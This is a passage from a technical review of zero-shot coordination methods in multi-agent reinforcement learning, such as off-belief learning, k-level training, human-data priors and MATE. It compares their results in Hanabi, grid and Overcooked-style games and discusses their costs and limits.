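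P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × π_BC(a_1 | s_1, g) × π_BC(a_2 | s_2, g) × …

Yu and colleagues fit level 0 to one set of games and test its predictions on others, so they can't simply choose it to suit whatever people did.

In the main task, a person and an agent move around an 8-by-8 grid. Each can reach a star or a triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. They can see each other's positions but can't talk. Yu and colleagues first had 190 people each play 30 games with an assigned goal. The imitation model predicted 79% of moves by people it hadn't trained on, compared with 45% when assuming that everyone takes the shortest path.

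The next experiment tested whether an agent can make its intentions easier to read. Yu and colleagues trained agents with a bonus for moves that would lead their model of a person to infer the right goal. They then showed 300 people sequences of four to eight moves and asked which goal each player was heading for. Each person saw moves from one of four policies. The two policies without the bonus were one that took the shortest path and one that moved like the imitation. People identified the goals of these two only 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They did significantly better with both policies that had the bonus, and best when the model of a person used the learned level 0 instead of shortest paths.

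In the final experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The most successful agent had trained with the level-1 model of a person, so it could plan for how people would interpret its moves. In one layout, it moved upwards early, which showed that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people joined it there. An agent trained by self-play moved downwards without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape. An agent trained as an ordinary best response to the imitation did better than self-play, but not significantly better than Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data.

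The gain depends on people trying to infer the agent's goal. In simulations with partners who did so, the agent trained with the level-1 model scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary best response. With partners who ignored its intentions, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary best response.

The model also predicts individual beliefs poorly. In a simpler task where people watched another player's moves and guessed the goal, it matched 57.6% of their guesses. People guessed correctly 59.4% of the time, so assuming that they always did would have predicted slightly more of their answers. Readable movement may help people even if they don't reason the way the formula describes. The grid tasks also don't test hidden information like Hanabi's, since both players can see the whole board.

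### When human games are scarce

Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of piKL3 is that it needs large amounts of data. In the hosted Hanabi challenge, a best response trained from 1,858 human games scored lower than off-belief learning, which used no human data. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of small human datasets.

A policy trained to imitate humans from few games soon reaches unfamiliar positions and plays badly there. An agent that trains with it learns to expect bad play. Self-play with a penalty made the challenge's human proxies more reliable, but those proxies started with training on tens of thousands of games. Search can also help, though its estimates still depend on an imitation of the partner.

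Another option is to train a network to play the game before training it to imitate people. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes this approach for Overcooked. The imitation network starts with the weights of an agent trained by self-play, so it can already cook and deliver dishes, and then trains on the human games. One variant updates only the last layer, which makes the network less likely to overfit a few records.

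Observationally augmented self-play, which Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed in 2019, trains agents by self-play but also rewards them for matching a small sample of their future partners' moves. This makes compatible conventions more likely to emerge. Hu and colleagues doubt that the method can represent a population with very different skill levels.

Some conventions are already written down, so agents may not need game records to learn them. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Bredell and colleagues (2025) added human-style conventions to the actions an agent can choose. A written description also raised the language model's score in the two-player challenge.

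### Whose conventions?

Human data usually describes one community, such as the H-Group players behind the challenge's proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill, so the games still contain a variety of styles. The piKL3 experiment is stronger evidence that such data can be useful outside the community it came from, because the agent played reasonably well with people recruited from many places. But it scored lower with expert testers than human experts did, which suggests that the source of the data still matters.

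A designer who knows which people an agent will work with may want it to learn their particular conventions. Using human data is more difficult when the partner could be anyone, or another designer's agent. Off-belief learning guarantees a unique result only when everyone starts from the same base policy, and two teams with different human data would start from different policies. In the pet game, suppose one team's data comes from people who switch the light on for a cat, and the other's from people who switch it on for a dog. Each team's agents would score 10 together, but a mixed pair would score −10. Agents trained from random play would score 5 in every pairing.

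If both teams collect large samples from the same population, they should at least agree about its strong habits. Weak habits are riskier, because a chance difference between the samples could lead the teams to adopt opposite rules. The teams could avoid this and restore the guarantee by using the same published imitation policy as their base. However, this is a form of prior agreement, which Treutlein and colleagues' stricter version of zero-shot coordination rules out.

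## Costs and conditions outside card games

Hanabi suits these methods unusually well. Its players take turns, its hints can't be false, and a program can easily swap one hidden hand for another. A designer with a different problem needs to know how much compute training will take and which of these properties their environment shares.

### What training costs

Cui and colleagues trained each level of their k-level hierarchies for 24 hours on a machine with 30 CPU cores and two GPUs. For five levels, the bill is:

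| Training | Machines in use at once | Total time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, one after another | 1 | 120 hours | 240 |
| Five levels together | 5 | 24 hours | 240 |
| Five levels and the extra best response (SyKLRBR) | 6 | 24 hours | 288 |

These figures are for a single run. A cross-play test with five runs of SyKLRBR takes 1,440 GPU-hours of training.

Off-belief learning needs more hardware per level. Hu and colleagues used 40 CPU cores and three GPUs, two to choose actions during games and one to train the network, plus one or two more GPUs to run the belief model. Each level requires training a belief model and then a policy, so five levels require ten training jobs in sequence. They report in their appendix that self-play agents trained for 40 hours on the same system. If each off-belief policy took that long on four or five GPUs, five levels would need 800 to 1,000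 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the belief models.

High-entropy self-play is a simpler method that may be enough, so it is sensible to try it first. It needs neither belief models nor levels, and Forkel and colleagues used it to set a new record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi. Anyone who only needs Hanabi partners may not have to train them, because the archive that Fukushima and Puphal used contains five off-belief agents for each level up to 5.

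Methods can differ greatly in how much training they need. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained most of the methods they compared for 30 million steps in simple grid games, but trained one for 3 billion.

### A simulator that can start from an imagined state

Off-belief learning has to copy the current game, replace the hidden part with a sample from the belief model, and continue playing from there. Software for a card game can do this, but nobody can pause a physical robot and change what is behind a closed door. Without such copies, the agent has to learn from what actually happened. Those outcomes depend on its partner's real reasons for acting, so private codes can form as they do in self-play.

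The partner in the copy must also behave as if the imagined state had been real all along. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues achieved this by limiting the network's memory to public information. This would be much harder with two robots that have explored different rooms, because the program would have to generate everything the partner had seen.

K-level training doesn't have this requirement, because each agent learns from ordinary games with the agent one level below. In practice it still needs a fast simulator; Cui and colleagues ran 6,400 games at once.

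### Hidden states that a model can predict

A Hanabi player's belief model has to predict only a few cards, and the player sees everything their partner does. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, contrast this with shared kitchens in which each cook sees only a small area. The hidden information in these kitchens changes as the cooks move, and it often includes the partner's position and actions.

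A random base policy causes a problem when a partner's actions are hidden. Visible actions from a random partner reveal nothing about its private information, but the belief model has to estimate hidden ones, and it will do so as if the partner had been wandering aimlessly.

Suppose a partner walks out of view in a long corridor, carrying an onion to a pot four steps away. If the partner stepped left or right at random, after four steps it would have a 6/16 chance of being back where it started and a 1/16 chance of being at the pot. A competent partner would almost certainly be at the pot. The choice of base policy also matters more here, because one that steps right more often than left leads to a different belief, even if it ignores all private information.

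Yang and colleagues take the opposite approach and train a network to predict where the partner really is and what it will do next. They tested their agent with 12 unfamiliar partners in four layouts but did not compare it with off-belief learning. It averaged 249 points in the most open layout, compared with 166 for the next-best method, but its lead in another was 1.4 points, well within the error. Part of the improvement may come from a second change, which made the simulated training partners more varied.

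### Who moves first

The uniqueness proof for off-belief learning requires a game of limited length in which one player acts at a time. In a kitchen or on a road, everyone acts at once, so the designer has to impose an artificial order of moves.

An order of moves makes the result unique but can't break a tie between equally good options, as the lever game showed. In Hu and colleagues' smallest example, two players each choose one of two options and score 1 point if they match. Even with an order of moves, off-belief and k-level agents both choose at random and average 0.5 points. If matching on one option were worth 1.1 points, both kinds of agent would choose that option.

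Order matters even more when the players have to do different things. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. The pair scores 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait and −10 if both go.

In k-level training, level 1 trains with a driver that goes or waits with equal probability. Going is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 1 = −4.5 and waiting is worth 0.5, so level 1 waits. Level 2 trains with a partner that always waits, so it goes. Level 3 waits, and higher levels continue to alternate. Each level coordinates perfectly with the level below, but two level-2 cars crash and two level-3 cars wait forever. The extra agent in SyKLRBR doesn't solve this. About 43% of its partners go, so it waits, and two such agents never cross.

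Off-belief learning can solve the junction if the designers agree on an order. Suppose they all treat the car on the right as moving first. The other car assumes this first move was random, so it waits. The car on the right expects this and goes, and the pair scores 1. But if one designer gives the first move to the car on the right and another to the car on the left, their cars will either both go or both wait. The order of moves serves as a right-of-way rule, and the designers have to agree on it beforehand, as drivers do.

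### Actions with a literal meaning

Unlike a Hanabi hint, a car's indicator light can be false, since a driver can signal left and turn right. An agent trained from a random base policy would ignore the light. It could still use the fact that the other car has stopped, because a stationary car can't enter the junction instantly, whatever its driver intends.

Some conventions have no basis in literal meaning. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can deduce which side of the road to drive on. Designers have to supply such rules.

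Ma and colleagues also study a game that people find easy even though a hint's literal meaning doesn't help. Two players each hold five face-up cards, each with a number and a letter. The first player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own as a hint. If the target is 2B and the first player has a 2B, most people would show it. But the rules allow any card to be shown, so a grounded partner considers all five cards equally likely to be the target. The first player then has no reason to prefer one hint over another, and higher off-belief levels, which build on this one, have no basis for choosing a hint either.

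The proposed solution is a network that compares the features of each possible action with the features of the cards the agent sees. After ordinary self-play, these agents scored higher in cross-play than the baseline methods for zero-shot coordination, including off-belief learning. The network made similarity easy to use, but chance decided whether the agents in a given run learned to point to similar cards or dissimilar ones. Agents coordinated almost perfectly with others that had learned the same convention, but scored close to zero with those that had learned the opposite one.

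Language raises the same issue, because statements can be false and random words convey nothing. A base policy that makes true statements at random would be closer to the literal listener in the Rational Speech Acts model. But its statements would depend on private facts, so the theorem about grounded play wouldn't cover it, and designers would have to agree on which true statements it makes and how often. No one appears to have published off-belief or k-level training for a language task. The closest evidence is an experiment by Hayler and colleagues, who prompted language models to look for the grounded solution rather than training them to.

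### A base policy that everyone would choose

Choosing uniformly among the legal moves is a natural starting point in Hanabi. The meaning of "random" is less clear when actions are continuous. A driver who picks steering angles uniformly doesn't pick turning circles uniformly, and two designers could reasonably differ on which to use. There also appear to be no published tests of off-belief learning or k-level training in continuous control.

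If every action is visible, the choice of base policy matters little for off-belief learning, because any base policy that ignores private information leads to the same beliefs. It can matter a great deal for k-level training, in which level 1 learns to play with the base policy. At the junction, level 1 waits if a random driver goes half the time. If the driver goes only 5% of the time, going is worth 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.05, so level 1 goes, and every later level's choice reverses too. Level 1 switches from waiting to going when the driver's probability of going falls below 1/12.

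The designers also need the same model of the environment. Off-belief learning has no guarantee when two designers use different simulators, because they are solving different games. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops the usual assumption that the game is common knowledge. Two versions of its training method did about equally well in a one-shot lever game, and the paper takes this as a sign that agents need several turns to exchange information.

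### A kitchen where nothing is hidden

In the cooking game Overcooked, both cooks can normally see the whole kitchen, so a partner's actions reveal no hidden facts and off-belief learning's treatment of past actions has little to correct. Agents from different training runs still often fail to coordinate when paired.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that many of these failures come from unfamiliar positions. They trained ten agents by self-play, recorded games between them, and used positions from those games as new starting points for further self-play. They repeated this ten times. The average scores were:

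| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with own partner | Ordinary self-play: in cross-play | Added starting positions: in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The added positions helped a great deal, but cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit were still 71 and 44 points below self-play. The training runs also shared positions with one another, which separate designers might not be able to do.

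K-level training can help agents handle unfamiliar positions because it starts with a partner that acts at random and so tries every action. Gessler and colleagues show this in a game where one player sees a pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, and whether the bulb's number is odd or even identifies the pet. Self-play agents learned to interpret only the buttons their partner usually pressed. An agent trained with a random partner, as at level 1, learned to interpret every button and scored perfectly with all partners.

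Coordination can be hard even when agents can see everything. Kang and colleagues tested four agents that had to reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with partners from the same training run and 77 with partners from other runs (cross-play). Kang and colleagues then penalised training partners for entering certain states, which made them find other ways to finish the task, and trained the main agent with these partners. This raised the cross-play score to 957. They tuned their own method to each environment but used the official implementations of competing methods, so the comparison may favour theirs. Even so, the designer of a fully visible environment has more reason to start with varied partners than with belief models.

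### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues also built kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In some, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both cooks but deducts points. This is the cat-and-dog game extended over time, and the researchers expect off-belief learning to do well by using the button. In others, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. The researchers expect off-belief learning to struggle there.

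Neither prediction was tested, and the methods that were tested all had trouble. In the simpler kitchen with a button, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others. Other-Play agents averaged 122 and 4, and Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 64 and 46.

A third kind of kitchen has neither a button nor feedback, so the second cook has to work out the recipe from what the first puts in the pot. A level-1 agent would infer nothing from those ingredients. But the cook who knows the recipe has a practical reason to add the right ingredient, so a level-2 agent could learn to infer the recipe from that choice, much as it learns to interpret useful hints in Hanabi. This is also untested.

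Off-belief agents from different training runs coordinated badly in Yokai, and SyKLRBR's results outside Hanabi were mixed. These results are a reason to be cautious about predictions based on theory alone.

### Imagined states for a single agent

Fictitious transitions, one part of off-belief learning, have proved useful even without a partner. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) use them in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* to correct a bias in training curricula. In their example, a self-driving car has to cope with rare patches of ice. Training on many icy roads gives it practice, but it may then drive slowly everywhere because it has learned to expect ice.

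Suppose a car earns 1 point for driving fast on a dry road, loses 20 for driving fast on ice, and always earns 0.5 for driving slowly. If half the training roads are icy and the car can't detect the ice, driving fast averages −9.5 points, so the car learns to drive slowly. If only 1% of real roads are icy, driving fast averages 0.79 points and is the better choice.

Their method, SAMPLR, still trains the car on icy roads but keeps it from learning that ice is more common than it is. At each step, it draws a fictitious state from a belief based on the real frequency of ice and what the car has observed, then uses that state to generate the reward and the next state. Jiang and colleagues proved that a policy which is optimal for this objective is also optimal under the real frequencies, for every situation that training covers. In two test domains, SAMPLR learned robust policies where the same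 curriculum without the correction failed.

Like off-belief learning, SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, but it also requires the real frequencies. SAMPLR corrects a distorted belief about the world, whereas off-belief learning deliberately uses an inaccurate belief about the partner.

### Coordinating through shared attention

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (October 2026) criticised off-belief learning, Other-Play and high-entropy training for assuming that suppressing arbitrary conventions can restore coordination. When several options are equally good, removing the bad reasons for choosing one still leaves agents without a good reason to choose any particular one. The matching game above supports their point.

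Their alternative, MATE, is based on the way people follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which records how much weight it gives to each part of the image. The partner receives this map at the next step. During training, an object detector marks the relevant objects, and the program adds a loss for each agent:

L = −Σ over objects e of q(e) × log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is the partner's future attention to it, weighted towards objects the partner will look at sooner. Agents therefore learn to look where their partner is about to look. MATE also uses Other-Play so that agents can't simply agree on a colour or a position.

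In the first test, two agents had to choose the same card out of five after seven steps of deliberation. MATE agents matched 87% of the time within a run and 82% across runs. Self-play agents always matched within a run but did no better than chance across runs. Other-Play agents matched at chance level both within and across runs, and agents with high-entropy training never beat chance across runs.

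This test strongly favours MATE, because the other agents receive no information about their partner before they choose. Even when its agents exchanged attention, MATE also fell to chance without the extra loss, and its agents returned to private conventions without Other-Play.

In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for self-play. The evidence for MATE is weaker in the kitchen without a button, where it averaged 132 ± 3 in cross-play, compared with 125 ± 14 for high-entropy training and 117 ± 11 for Other-Play. Benintendi and colleagues found that centring each agent's image on that agent raised Other-Play's score from the 47 points that Gessler and colleagues had reported to 117, a far larger difference than MATE's lead.

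Attention isn't grounded information in the strict sense, since an agent can look at one card and choose another, so a level-1 off-belief agent would ignore its partner's attention map. MATE also requires every partner to produce and share such a map, which makes it unsuitable for partners built without one. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners, so it is unknown whether it could follow a person's gaze.

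### Adapting to a partner during an episode

MATE agents can agree on a card because each responds to what the other is doing now. Off-belief agents can't build a new convention this way, and the kitchens with delivery feedback show why.

Suppose there are two equally likely recipes, and one is drawn at random for each delivery. The cook who knows the recipe puts a plate on the left for one and on the right for the other. The second cook doesn't know this code and has to guess the first time, but the feedback reveals what the plate's position meant whether or not the guess was correct. If the second cook trusts the code from then on, the pair can expect 9.5 correct deliveries out of ten.

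An agent trained from a random base policy would expect only five. It remembers where the plate was and which recipe was correct, but it assumes a random partner put the plate there, so it treats the match as a coincidence. Adding levels doesn't help, because level 1 has no reason to prefer one side for the plate, so level 2 and every later level learn that the plate's position means nothing. The agent's policy can respond to the whole episode so far, but its assumption about the past stops it from learning what this partner means.

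Other methods haven't solved the problem either. In the two kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built to test it, the best average cross-play scores were 6 and 23 points, both from Fictitious Co-Play, while self-play agents scored 145 and 194 with their own partners. More recent work, such as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), aims to build agents that change their strategy after seeing how a new partner plays.
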